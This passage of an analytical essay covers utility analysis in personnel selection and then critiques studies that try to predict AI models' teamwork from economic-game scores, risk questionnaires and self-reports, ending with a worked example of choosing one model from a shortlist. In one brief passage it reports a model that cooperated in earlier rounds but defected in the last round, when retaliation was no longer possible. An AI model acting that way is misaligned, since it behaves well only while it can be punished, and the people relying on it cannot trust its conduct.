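Boudreau (1990), in *"Cost-Benefit" Analysis Applied to Personnel/Human Resource Management Decisions*, applies this reasoning to information in general. Better information has value only if it corrects decisions and those corrections matter. In his example, a firm considers a $1 million computer system that would correct 18 wrongly graded jobs a year for five years. Each error costs $40,000, so the system would save $3.6 million. It would break even at five corrections a year. The firm therefore doesn't need to know whether the true number is 18 or 12, and should not pay much to find out.

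To decide whether it needs both tests, the plant has to compare the extra benefit of the second test with its extra cost, which a break-even value for the pair does not show. Adding the Test of Learning Ability to the Wonderlic costs about $1,640 and raises validity for the overall rating by 0.02, which gives a first-year break-even value of about $1,840. With the reversed weights, the second test adds nothing measurable, so no SDy would justify buying it.

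Cascio and Boudreau say that the break-even SDy is often below even the most conservative estimates. This is true for the secretaries mainly because the tests are cheap. Suppose the plant considered a half-day exercise that cost $200 per applicant and also raised validity by 0.07. Testing 600 people would cost $120,000 a year, and SDy would have to be about $38,000 to recover that in the first year. Even over six years of service, SDy would have to be about $8,800, more than the 40% rule gives. The exercise could pay only if the plant gave it to a shortlist, after the cheaper tests had screened out most applicants.

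## How managers respond to utility estimates

Even after the corrections, the two ability tests were worth about $118,000 to the secretaries' plant over ten years, and they cost less than $5 per applicant. A manager who trusted the calculation would buy them. Psychologists had hoped that a dollar figure would persuade managers who were unmoved by a correlation, but they were slow to test whether it did. In the conference paper *Future Utility Analysis Research*, Boudreau (1995) could point to only one published study of how utility information affects managers' decisions, and its results were discouraging.

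### Five experiments with hypothetical tests

In *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, Latham and Whyte (1994) asked 143 experienced managers about a proposal to adopt a valid selection procedure. Some also received a utility analysis that estimated substantial net financial benefits. Those managers supported the proposal less than the ones who had not seen the analysis.

Three years later, *The Futility of Utility Analysis Revisited: When Even an Expert Fails* (Whyte and Latham, 1997) tested whether an expert's support would make utility analysis more persuasive. The study randomly assigned 41 experienced managers to three groups. The control group read a hypothetical psychologist's advice to adopt new selection procedures, a second group also received a utility analysis, and a third received both the analysis and an expert's support for it. As the subtitle indicates, the expert's support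 did not help. But with about 14 managers per group, two groups have to differ by roughly 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Carson, Becker and Henderson (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, suspected that the wording of the 1994 material had caused the negative effect. Their two studies, with 145 and 186 participants, did not replicate it. They also rewrote the scenarios. Managers understood the new versions better, and the revised utility information had a low-to-moderate positive effect on how acceptable they found the proposal. Their ratings were still disappointingly low whichever version they read. The 1994 result therefore looks fragile, but the later studies give little reason to expect a utility estimate to persuade a reluctant manager.

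In the last of the five experiments, *Utility analysis: do estimates and format matter?* (Macan, Lemming and Foster, 2013) asked 185 managers from various organisations whether they would accept and implement a new test. The experiment varied the size of the dollar estimate and whether a table accompanied it. Neither made a difference overall, although the managers said they used the utility information in their decisions.

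Those two findings can both be true. A manager who only wants to know whether a test pays for itself has no reason to care by how much, and break-even analysis is based on much the same reasoning. If the result holds outside the experiment, an analyst also has little to lose by making the corrections that cut the secretaries' estimate by more than 90%.

In all five experiments, the managers judged a hypothetical proposal and had no budget at stake. Boudreau raised this point about the 1994 study and added that it varied only a few of the many inputs to a utility estimate.

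### Why a manager might discount the figure

The sums may be too large for managers to believe, although the 2013 experiment, the most direct test of this explanation, didn't support it. The estimate for the federal programmers was $37.8 million for testing that cost $12,360, a return of about 3,000 to 1. A manager who saw that ratio in any other investment proposal would look for the mistake. The experiment may have found no support because even its smaller figure struck managers as too good to be true.

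Carson and his colleagues tested whether managers resisted the method because it was hard to follow. A clearer version helped, so confusion probably explains part of the resistance, but the remaining low ratings must have some other cause.

Managers may also feel that they are being sold something. The psychologist who recommends a test often stands to gain from its adoption, and a large dollar figure can make the recommendation sound like a sales pitch. The expert in Whyte and Latham's experiment may have strengthened that impression, but the experiment can't show whether this happened, because the expert also added authority and information.

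*How the unintended consequences of organizational interventions complicate the assessment* (Murphy, 2012) draws two other explanations from the research. Financial projections lose credibility when nobody explains how the test will produce the money, and when they leave out consequences that managers can foresee. A cognitive ability test will probably raise productivity, but it also makes the employer more vulnerable to charges of racial discrimination, and even a well-validated test is expensive to defend. A manager who has dealt with such a case will notice that the standard formula has no term for that expense. Macan and her colleagues also advise practitioners to discuss legal liability and the company's reputation alongside the dollar estimate.

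Some of the doubts concern the calculation itself. Skarlicki, Latham and Whyte (1996), in *Utility Analysis: Its Evolution and Tenuous Role in Human Resource Management Decision Making*, observed that few firms seem to use the method, and pointed out that it ignores the outside labour market and what things other than people contribute to performance. Cascio (1996), in *The Role of Utility Analysis in the Strategic Management of Organizations*, agreed that the method had not caught on. He blamed technical problems, unpersuasive presentation, and researchers' failure to study the activities that managers consider important to their own success. He thought all of these could be overcome.

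A manager can also believe an estimate and still reject the proposal. Boudreau describes a company that considered gainsharing, a bonus scheme that pays workers part of the savings they produce. The utility analysis suggested large gains for the workers directly affected, but the managers rejected the scheme, partly because it seemed unfair to employees in other units. The experiments mostly measured support for a proposal, so they are an imperfect guide to whether managers believed the estimate.

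### Tracing the steps from test to profit

In 2010 Winkler, König and Kleinmann proposed causal chain analysis as an alternative to the usual utility estimate. The analyst sets out the steps by which a personnel programme is supposed to affect the firm's finances, and estimates how strongly each step affects the next. For a sales test, the chain might run from test scores to service quality to repeat purchases to profit. A manager who doubts that better service brings customers back can challenge that link without accepting or rejecting the whole estimate.

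Boudreau's example of a visible link is a 1987 study he published with Florin-Thuma on performance feedback for staff in a fast-food restaurant. The managers watched the size of the yogurt servings because it determined how much stock they used for each dollar of sales. Nobody could connect one employee's overall performance with those costs, so the researchers could not estimate SDy. Instead, they measured how the feedback changed serving sizes and calculated the saving in stock directly. The managers said the analysis had changed how they evaluated programmes affecting their employees, but the study did not test whether the visible link was the reason.

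A chain for a hiring test will usually be longer, and the expected effect shrinks with each link. Suppose test scores correlate 0.3 with service quality, service quality correlates 0.3 with repeat sales, and the test affects repeat sales only through service. The correlation between test scores and repeat sales is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A firm that hires the top-scoring half of applicants can expect service quality to rise by 0.24 standard deviations, but repeat sales by only 0.07.

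The usual formula can hide this loss. Boudreau notes that researchers often take the validity coefficient for one outcome, such as learning or staff turnover, and multiply it by the SDy for the value of overall performance. This makes sense only if the two outcomes correlate almost perfectly. In the sales example, multiplying the validity for service quality by the standard deviation of repeat sales would overstate the gain more than threefold.

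The links can be hard to measure even after they are set out. Better department managers plausibly raise a shop's profits, but the study of the home-products chain could hardly estimate by how much.

### Simpler ways to report a correlation

Other researchers have tried to make validity itself easier to understand, without converting it to dollars. *Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?* (Brooks, Dalal and Nolan, 2014) compared r and r² with newer measures such as the BESD and the common-language effect size. The common-language effect size is the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score will also perform better. For r = 0.3 it is 60%, which matches the 27 pairs out of 45 among the ten candidates at the start. People found the newer measures more understandable and useful. When training programmes were described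 with these measures, people also rated the programmes as more effective and were willing to pay more for them.

In *Lost in Translation* (Litano, Collmus and Zhang, 2018), Don Zhang recalls a personnel director who complained that most selection methods predict "only about 50%". The director was thinking of the old validities of about 0.5, and Zhang objects that these explain 25% of the variance, not 50%. But by Brogden's result, a test with a validity of 0.5 achieves half of the maximum possible gain, so the director happened to give the more useful percentage.

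Zhang prefers expectancy charts, which are expectancy tables drawn as graphs. His example is a college admission test that correlates 0.30 with grades. The relationship looks unimpressive on a scatter plot, but the chart shows that students in the top fifth on the test have about a 70% chance of making the list of high achievers, compared with less than 25% for those in the bottom fifth. That gap is larger than the Taylor–Russell model allows for r = 0.30, which is at most about 67% versus 33%. The data may not follow the bell curves the model assumes, or the chart may make the test look better than it is, so it would help to know how many students are in each band.

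Voss and Lake (2020) made the widest comparison of displays in *Communicating Validity Information to Differentially Experienced Audiences*. They told people that structured interviews have a validity of 0.57 and unstructured ones 0.20, showing each person this information in one of eight forms. The figures come from a 1994 meta-analysis, and the revised estimates show a smaller difference. The final samples were 246 students, 245 working adults without hiring experience and 144 hiring managers. For five of the eight forms, the table gives the average ratings of how useful structured interviews seemed.

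| Form of the information | Students | Working adults | Hiring managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 3.52 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| r² | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.83 |
| BESD | 3.82 | 3.99 | 4.06 |
| Common-language effect size | 3.79 | 4.04 | 4.16 |
| Taylor–Russell figures | 3.94 | 4.28 | 4.05 |

Voss and Lake combined r with r² and compared them with the six newer forms. The newer forms improved understanding and slightly raised the perceived usefulness of structured interviews. The benefit was largest among students and close to zero among hiring managers, the audience that matters most. Voss and Lake suggest that managers rely on their own experience of interviewing, or see practical obstacles to structured interviews that a validity figure does not address.

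The separate averages suggest that much of the disadvantage of the traditional forms comes from r². Hiring managers who saw plain r rated structured interviews about as highly as those who saw the newer forms, and said they understood the information about as well. With only about 18 managers per form, the study can't rule out modest differences, but it gives little reason to think that r itself puts managers off.

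These ratings of understanding were also self-reported. The dissertation *Using Icon Array as a Visual Aid for Communicating Validity Information*, which Scott Highhouse supervised, included an objective test of understanding. Icon arrays show a group of people as rows of small symbols, with those who succeed in a different colour. People answered more questions correctly with an icon array than with a bar graph, and judged the array more useful than the BESD. The array was equally useful to people with good and poor graph-reading skills, whereas the BESD and the bar graph were more useful to people with good skills.

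### When a display persuades without informing

People can think better of a test after seeing smaller validity coefficients, even when those coefficients describe something irrelevant. *Apples, oranges, and ironing boards* (Childers, Highhouse and Brooks, 2022) showed this with 350 lay people and a test of sales ability. Participants who first saw weaker coefficients for medical treatments viewed the test more favorably, by 0.68 standard deviations, than those who saw only the test's own coefficients. The effect was just as strong in a third group, who first saw weaker coefficients for absurd or nonsensical relationships. Comparing psychological tests with familiar medicines, as is commonly advised, may therefore improve opinions of a test, but apparently because the medical coefficients are smaller and not because they describe medicines.

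The finding complicates some advice from two of the same researchers. In *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, Highhouse and Brooks (2023) want psychologists to stop grading validities by the usual benchmarks of 0.1 for small, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for large. They propose 0.07, 0.16 and 0.29, taken from nearly 8,000 published correlations between attitudes and behaviour. An employer's test with r = 0.3 then moves from medium to large. The new label correctly reflects the fact that few such correlations in applied psychology are stronger, but the test will still pick the same people.

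They also recommend comparing a test with random hiring to show what it adds. This comparison is fair for a firm with no other method, but it overstates what the test adds for a firm that already interviews its applicants.

Lay people's scepticism can also be reasonable. *Lay people are unimpressed by the effect sizes typically reported in psychological science* reports two studies in which 1,204 online participants saw effects graphed in several formats and found the effects small, rather meaningless and unconvincing. Psychologists typically report correlations between 0.11 and 0.30. With a test at the bottom of that range, a firm that hires the top half of applicants raises its success ratio from 50% to between 53% and 54%, which many employers could reasonably call small.

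Voss and Lake's results suggest that exaggerating a test's benefits may not even make people rate it as more useful. The BESD converts validities of 0.57 and 0.20 into success rates of 78.5% and 60%. Under the Taylor–Russell model, the rates are 69% and 56% if the firm hires the top half of applicants and half of all applicants would succeed. The common-language figures are also 69% and 56%. Across all three audiences, people who saw the BESD rated the usefulness of structured interviews at 3.95 on average, and those who saw the common-language figures rated it at 3.98.

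## Whether 41 language models' play in games predicted their teamwork

Every way of presenting a test's value, from the Taylor–Russell tables to an icon array, starts from a validity coefficient. Employers can look one up for most hiring tests, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate one for an AI cooperation measure. That would require scoring a set of models on a game, observing the same models doing realistic work, and correlating the two sets of results across models.

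In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had large language models play six games from behavioural economics, then work in teams to write scientific reports. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the strongest current systems were not included. The first version of the paper, from April, linked the games to the reports for 34 models under 1,462 conditions. An October revision raised this to 41 models, 3,473 conditions and 17,388 runs.

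### Weakest-Link and O-Ring

In the standard Weakest-Link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each player receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all ten choose 10, each gets 10 points. If one chooses 0 instead, that player gets 0 points and the other nine lose 10 points each.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Ten workers in two teams of five share a pool of 200 units. Each withdraws between 0 and 10 units to work with, and pays one point per unit. A worker's quality is the withdrawal divided by 10, and a team's production is

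1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of the five members' qualities).

If both teams produce at least 50, the ten workers share a reward of 200 points, or 20 each. If either team falls short, nobody gets a reward, but each worker still loses points for what they withdrew. The table shows what happens in each game when all ten players choose the same number.

| Everyone chooses | Weakest-Link payoff | O-Ring team production | O-Ring payoff |
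|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 8 | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 10 |

A player can't gain by free riding in either game once the others have settled on the best joint choice. In Weakest-Link, a player who drops from 10 to 9 saves one point of effort but loses two points of reward. In O-Ring, a worker who drops from 6 to 5 while the others stay at 6 cuts the team's production to 46, and everyone loses the 20 points. A model that played only for its own points would therefore play both games well if it could do the arithmetic and predicted that the others would do it too. The scores depend at least as much on calculation and on trust in the other players as on willingness to give something up.

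The two scores also differ in what a high number means. In Weakest-Link, more effort is always better for the group if everyone matches it, but in O-Ring, larger withdrawals help the team only up to a point and are wasteful beyond it. If three members of one team take 10 units each while everyone else takes 6, the pool shrinks just enough to push the other team's production below 50.

The other four games were a public goods game, two common-pool games, and a collective-risk game. In the public goods game, players keep tokens or contribute them to shared funds. In both common-pool games, players take tokens from a shared pool, and in one of them they can also fine each other. In the collective-risk game, players must jointly reach a target or face a 50% chance of losing everything they saved.

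### Scientific reports on a shared budget

For the realistic task, copies of one model filled every role in four teams of two or three members. A data team prepared a dataset, a modelling team analysed it, an evaluation team checked the analysis, and a writing team produced the report. The four datasets included one on ecology and one on biomarkers. The teams passed files to each other and could send messages or ask for work to be redone, though they rarely did either.

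Another language model graded each report on three outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* is the share of seven standard sections, such as methods and results, that have real content.
- *Quality* covers method and presentation, including whether the report gives specific numbers, uses statistical tests and draws on the other teams' work.
- *Accuracy* is how well the report captures the patterns known to be in the data. For the ecology dataset, this includes giving the right number of species.

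Users of the reports would care most about accuracy, the outcome on which the graders agreed least. When Kumar and colleagues had a second model grade most of the April reports, the two graders' scores correlated 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. That is about the same as the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker.

All the teams in a run shared one budget, from $0.50 to $10, which paid for the text that the models read and wrote. This was meant to create the tension between private use and the common good that the games measure. But the budget must rarely have run short, because at the study's prices a run with the median amount of text cost about 14 cents, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents a run. In the April results, a larger budget had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes. If the teams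 rarely faced scarcity, the reports give little information about how they would have handled it.

### Slopes with opposite signs

Kumar and colleagues estimated how much each outcome changes when a model's score on one game rises by one standard deviation and its other scores stay the same.

| Game score and outcome | April, 34 models | October, 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| O-Ring withdrawal: accuracy | −0.008 | −0.023 |
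| O-Ring withdrawal: quality | −0.146 | −0.162 |
| O-Ring withdrawal: completeness | −0.216 | −0.232 |
| Weakest-Link effort: accuracy | +0.048 | positive |
| Weakest-Link effort: quality | +0.091 | negative |
| Weakest-Link effort: completeness | +0.150 | negative |

Models that withdrew more in O-Ring wrote worse reports on every outcome in both versions. The October slope for completeness is large, equivalent to about one and a half of the seven sections for each standard deviation of withdrawal. The April and October samples overlap heavily, so the October result is not an independent replication, but the O-Ring result held when new models were added.

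The Weakest-Link result changed between the April and October versions of the paper. In April, models that chose more effort in the game wrote reports that were more accurate, higher in quality and more complete. In October, their reports were still more accurate, but lower in quality and less complete. The revision added newer models and many more conditions, and controlled for each model's score on a mathematics benchmark. Any of these changes could have reversed the results for quality and completeness. The abstract still says that models that coordinate effectively in games produce better reports on all three outcomes, which matches only the April results.

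On the October signs, a model's restraint in O-Ring and its effort in Weakest-Link both predict higher accuracy, but restraint predicts more complete reports and effort predicts less complete ones. Averaging them into one cooperation score would hide this difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two measures are uncorrelated and have validities of 0.3 and 0.2 for accuracy, and 0.3 and −0.2 for completeness. Their average then has a validity of (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ √2, or 0.35, for accuracy, but only 0.07 for completeness. If effort had the stronger relationship with completeness, the average would have a negative validity, and choosing the highest-scoring models would mean choosing those that tend to leave reports unfinished. Anyone using such a score has to decide which outcome matters before deciding whether a high score is good.

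Some of the odd signs also have a simple explanation. In the April data, several of the smallest models put nearly maximum effort into Weakest-Link, extracted nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed far more than necessary in the collective-risk game. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models did not distinguish between the games and defaulted to extreme strategies. A model that answers 10 in every game will look generous when the number is a contribution, but greedy when it is the amount taken from the common pool.

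Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues mostly treat a low withdrawal as conserving a shared resource. But their conclusion says the poor performers "withdraw from joint processes", as if they had stopped taking part, and a worker who stops taking part in the game withdraws nothing.

### Why a slope is not a validity coefficient

The figures in the table are partial slopes, not plain correlations. Each is the estimated difference in teamwork between models that differ on one game but match on the other five and on several measures of capability. In April these measures were the model's size, whether it reasoned at length before answering, and its scores on a knowledge benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.

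With two predictors, the partial slope of the first, in standard deviations, is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two validities and r₁₂ is the correlation between the predictors. If the validities are 0.30 and 0.20 and the predictors correlate 0.90, the slopes are 0.63 and −0.37. The second predictor has a negative slope although, used alone, it would pick better candidates than chance.

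The April results for the two common-pool games seem to be an example of this. One standard deviation more extraction was associated with 0.83 higher quality in the plain game and 0.63 lower quality in the game with fines. Quality cannot exceed 1, so raising a model's extraction in the plain game by two standard deviations could not raise its quality by the implied 1.66. The two games are nearly identical, and a model that extracts heavily in one probably does so in the other, so the large slopes mostly cancel. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that responsiveness to punishment is what matters. That may be right, but the estimate depends on the few models that behaved very differently in the two games.

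Partial slopes are relevant to someone who already knows how capable each model is, much as the secretaries' plant already had its office tests. But to work out what a new score adds, that person needs to know how much it raises the combined validity, which a slope alone does not show.

Neither the main results nor the appendices report the plain correlation between any game score and any outcome across models. Readers could calculate it from the data that Kumar and colleagues say they are releasing, by averaging each model's reports and correlating the 41 averages with the 41 game scores.

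### Conditions are not candidates

The slopes come with narrow margins of error, because the analysis treats every combination of model and condition as a separate observation. In simplified form, the equation for the outcome of model i under condition k is

outcome = α + β × (game scores of i) + γ × (features of k) + δ × (capability of i) + error.

The equation has an independent error for each observation but no term for traits of model i that the predictors miss. If one model formats its files badly, for example, and no predictor captures this, all its reports will be worse, and the analysis will count each one as new evidence about the effect of its game scores.

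A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If each model contributes m observations and those observations share a fraction ρ of the unexplained variance, the margin of error for a model-level predictor should be about √[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times as wide. The April analysis has about 43 conditions per model. The paper doesn't report ρ, but if it is 0.2, which is only a guess, the margins should be about three times as wide.

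The April interval for Weakest-Link effort and completeness would then widen from [0.08, 0.22] to roughly [−0.07, 0.37], and the interval for quality would also just include zero. Both slopes changed sign in October, which would be very surprising if the published intervals were right but much less surprising if the wider ones were. The O-Ring slopes for quality and completeness would still be clearly negative, but the small slope for accuracy would not.

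The method also lets the report scores influence the estimate of each model's disposition in the games. Kumar and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the estimates more coherent. It is a drawback for selection, at least for games with noisy scores, because someone choosing a model has not yet seen its reports.

One of their side analyses does use a single observation per model. They counted cooperative and self-interested words in the teams' discussions and tested whether models that played closer to the best joint outcome in the games used more or fewer such words. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant relationships. Cooperative words as a whole averaged 22 per 1,000 words, and the interval for the effect ran from 24 fewer to 62 more, so the analysis could have missed a large effect in either direction.

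### How little 41 models can establish

Suppose someone calculates the missing correlation and gets r = 0.30. To find its margin of error, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for n candidates. Here z is 0.310, and with 41 models the standard error is 0.162. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.008 to 0.627, which converts back to correlations from −0.01 to 0.56. The table shows the interval for other numbers of models.

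| Number of models | 95% interval when the observed r is 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 11 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| 29 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 41 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 320 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

With 41 models, the interval for the measure's validity runs from useless to better than any single hiring method in the revised estimates. It would take about 320 models to be reasonably sure that the validity lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

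Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 rounds of simulation are enough to estimate a model's score on a game reliably, so running each model more often does not help much. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 41 models. With that many, a correlation has to reach 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true validity were 0.2, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in four, and any significant estimate would be at least 50% too high.

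The interval also assumes that the 41 models are independent draws from a larger population, but many are closely related. Ten entries are from one family, Qwen3, and some of those are the same underlying model run with and without lengthy reasoning. Related models tend to play and write alike, so the 41 provide less information than 41 unrelated models would. The conditions are also spread unevenly, with 179 for one small model and six for the largest Gemma 4 model.

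### Risk surveys, lotteries and self-reports

Other researchers have compared disposition scores with behaviour in more realistic settings, but for traits other than cooperation. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested whether a model's attitude to risk predicts the advice it gives. They started with 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret. They collected 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for retraining and start a new career. Each model wrote its advice, and a separate model judged how risky that advice was.

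One predictor was a questionnaire designed for people, which asks how likely the respondent would be to take a skydiving class or voice an unpopular opinion. The other was a set of choices between a gamble and a guaranteed sum, the usual method in experimental economics. The questionnaire predicted how risky a model's advice was and which advice 254 human participants preferred, while the gamble choices predicted neither.

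The failure of the lotteries comes closest to a direct warning about economic games. With prizes of about $10, many models treated the choice as a math problem and picked the option with the higher expected value, so models that behaved quite differently elsewhere got the same score. Raising the prizes to $1,000 or more separated the models, but the scores still did not predict their advice. Most Anthropic models looked fairly tolerant of risk on the questionnaire but averse to it in the large lotteries. Models could easily treat a token-sharing game with stated payoffs as arithmetic too.

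Fish and colleagues also took more care with repeated observations. In one analysis of 44,196 pieces of advice, they accounted for clustering, because the advice came from only 29 models and 254 people. Each extra point on the seven-point questionnaire raised the chance of recommending the riskier option by 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3. Ignoring the clustering would have produced a far smaller margin of error.

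They then tried the questionnaire on seven models released after the original data collection. Two were too inconsistent to include, and the other five fell loosely along the line fitted to the first 29. An employer would want a predictor tested on new candidates like this, though five is a very small sample.

Asking models about themselves works less well in some other settings. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific task, then gave them the task. The models' answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, which covered risk-taking in a card game, honesty about confidence, and giving in to social pressure. Scores on the Big Five, the standard broad personality traits, correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

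Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the 0.40 by averaging correlations that were each measured within one model, across about 54 variations in its settings and instructions. It shows whether a model that says it will be more careful under some settings actually is, not whether the model that claims to be the most careful of the 11 really is. So although 0.40 would be a respectable validity coefficient, it can't be read as one for comparing models. The correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

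The relationship also depended on the model having its earlier answers in context. For most models, it disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, as they normally would be in deployment. It persisted more for honesty than for giving in to social pressure, where it collapsed.

Comparisons between models have given weaker results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with statements about themselves to their behaviour in scenarios written to match those statements. The self-reports often did not predict how the models ranked on a trait. Han and others had also found, in an earlier study, that models could have coherent personality profiles that did not predict their choices, a result Kocielnik and colleagues set out to explain.

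None of these studies gives a correlation across models between a cooperation measure and conduct in realistic work. Anyone who enters 0.2 or 0.4 in the Taylor–Russell formula for such a measure is taking that number from hiring research. The O-Ring slopes and the risk questionnaire make it plausible that some disposition scores are related to later behaviour, but the lottery result makes it equally plausible that scores from a particular game are not.

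### Studies that only show models differ

Many more papers report how models play games but don't test the same models on any other task. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models hardly differed in coordination games.

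The results come from games, so they cannot support Affonso's claim that these dispositions determine the cooperative outcomes of every economic interaction the models mediate. A large spread between candidates is necessary for a useful predictor but not sufficient. Applicants also differ greatly in their handwriting, yet handwriting analysis has a validity of about zero.

The spread in models' scores depends on the rules of the game. Affonso's models played repeated games of five to twenty rounds and could see what had happened before. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in social dilemmas without repetition or any other mechanism to sustain cooperation, and nearly all of them defected, most often 100% of the time. A cooperation measure built on those games would have no validity, even if the models behaved very differently in deployment, because almost every model would get the same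 score.

An average cooperation rate can also hide important changes between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about 56% of its choices overall and in more than half of games in the ninth of ten rounds. It never cooperated in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Last-round cooperation may predict how an agent acts when nobody can punish it better than the average does, but Affonso did not test this on any realistic task.

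Even a well-established validity might not hold for later models. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. A hiring test can draw on decades of data because applicants change slowly, but a validity study of AI models takes months, and developers may have replaced many of the models by the time it is finished.

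## Choosing one AI model from a shortlist

Nobody yet knows r for an AI cooperation measure, but the arithmetic developed for hiring shows what such a measure would be worth if its r were as high as that of ordinary hiring tests.

In an invented example, an organisation wants a team of AI agents, all copies of one model, to do 100,000 jobs a year, and has five candidate models. Each job the team fails to complete costs $5. Models complete half of their jobs on average, with a standard deviation between models of 10 percentage points. Each candidate plays a set of economic games, and the resulting cooperation measure correlates 0.30 with the share of jobs a model completes.

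Ten percentage points of 100,000 jobs is 10,000 jobs, so SDy is $50,000 a year. The expected gain is r × SDy × the selection intensity, as with the federal programmers. Only the selection intensity needs a new calculation.

### The best of five scores

The chance that all five candidates score below some value x is the chance that one does, Φ(x), raised to the fifth power. The highest score therefore has the density 5 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁴, where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. Multiplying this by x and integrating gives an average of 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The same method gives the average scores of the other four:

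| Rank on the cooperation measure | Average score, in standard deviations | Expected completion rate | Yearly value compared with an average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 53.5% | $17,400 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 51.5% | $7,400 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | $0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 48.5% | −$7,400 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 46.5% | −$17,400 |

Choosing the top scorer gains 0.30 × 1.16 × 10, or about 3.5 percentage points, worth $17,400 a year. If the top scorer is unavailable, the second choice is worth $10,000 less.

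Choosing one model from five is a selection ratio of 0.20, for which the large-pool formula gives a selection intensity of 1.40 and a gain of $21,000. Both figures are 20% too high. The top 200 of 1,000 models would average 1.40. If an organisation instead divided the 1,000 at random into 200 shortlists of five and took the best model from each, it would still select 200 models, but not the same ones. About a third of the shortlists would contain none of the top 200, so the organisation would have to take a lower-ranked model. About a quarter would contain two or more, so it would have to reject at least one of them. The error is very small for an employer hiring 20 people from a single pool of 100, whose hires average 1.39.

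The next table varies the length of the shortlist and the validity. The last four columns give the expected gain per year.

| Models on the shortlist | Average top score | Large-pool figure | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | $5,600 | $8,500 | $11,300 | $22,600 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.09 | $8,500 | $12,700 | $16,900 | $33,900 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.40 | $11,600 | $17,400 | $23,300 | $46,500 |
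| 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 | $15,400 | $23,100 | $30,800 | $61,600 |

Going from five models to ten raises the gain by about as much as going from r = 0.3 to r = 0.4. Each added model helps less than the one before, so at r = 0.3 the fifth adds about $2,000 a year to the expected gain and the tenth about $800. These gains depend on the extra models being as good on average as the others. An organisation that has already listed the five most promising models will probably lower the average by adding five more.

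The table also assumes that the candidates are unrelated. Suppose instead that all five come from one developer's model family, and that the traits they share account for half the variance between models in both game scores and job completion. The five would then differ from each other only 71% as much as unrelated models do, and the gain would fall from $17,400 to $12,300, even if r were still 0.30 within the family.

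### What the buyer already knows

So far the comparison has been with choosing at random, which is as unrealistic for AI models as it was for secretaries. Almost any buyer will look at capability benchmarks first. Suppose a benchmark has a validity of 0.50 for job completion. If it is uncorrelated with the cooperation measure, the best-weighted composite of the two has a validity of 0.58, and adding the games is worth about $4,800 a year. If the two correlate 0.30, the composite has a validity of only 0.52, and adding the games is worth about $1,400 a year.

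The gain also lasts only as long as the organisation keeps the model. The federal programmers stayed for almost ten years, but an organisation may replace an AI model within months. If it replaces the model after six months, the gain falls from $17,400 to $8,700.

Both corrections affect the break-even value of r, which for the five-model shortlist is the cost of testing divided by $58,150. If running and interpreting the games takes $2,000 of staff time, r has to reach only 0.03 over a year. At $10,000, r has to reach 0.17 over a year and 0.34 over six months, which is more than the example assumes.

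It can be hard to show that a test exceeds a break-even value as low as 0.03. Even with an observed correlation of 0.30, a study of 41 models could not quite rule out a true correlation of zero.

### One model doing every job

An employer that hires a hundred people can count on good and bad luck largely cancelling out, but the organisation in the example chooses one model and uses it for every job, so its luck does not cancel out in this way.

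Over many jobs, chance has little effect on a model's completion rate. If a model would complete half of its jobs in the long run, chance moves its actual rate over 100,000 jobs by only about 0.16 percentage points. But the long-run rate is uncertain, because the cooperation measure doesn't capture most of what makes one model better than another. Every copy of the model shares these unmeasured traits, so their effects don't average out across jobs.

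Across many such shortlists, the chosen model's result has a variance of

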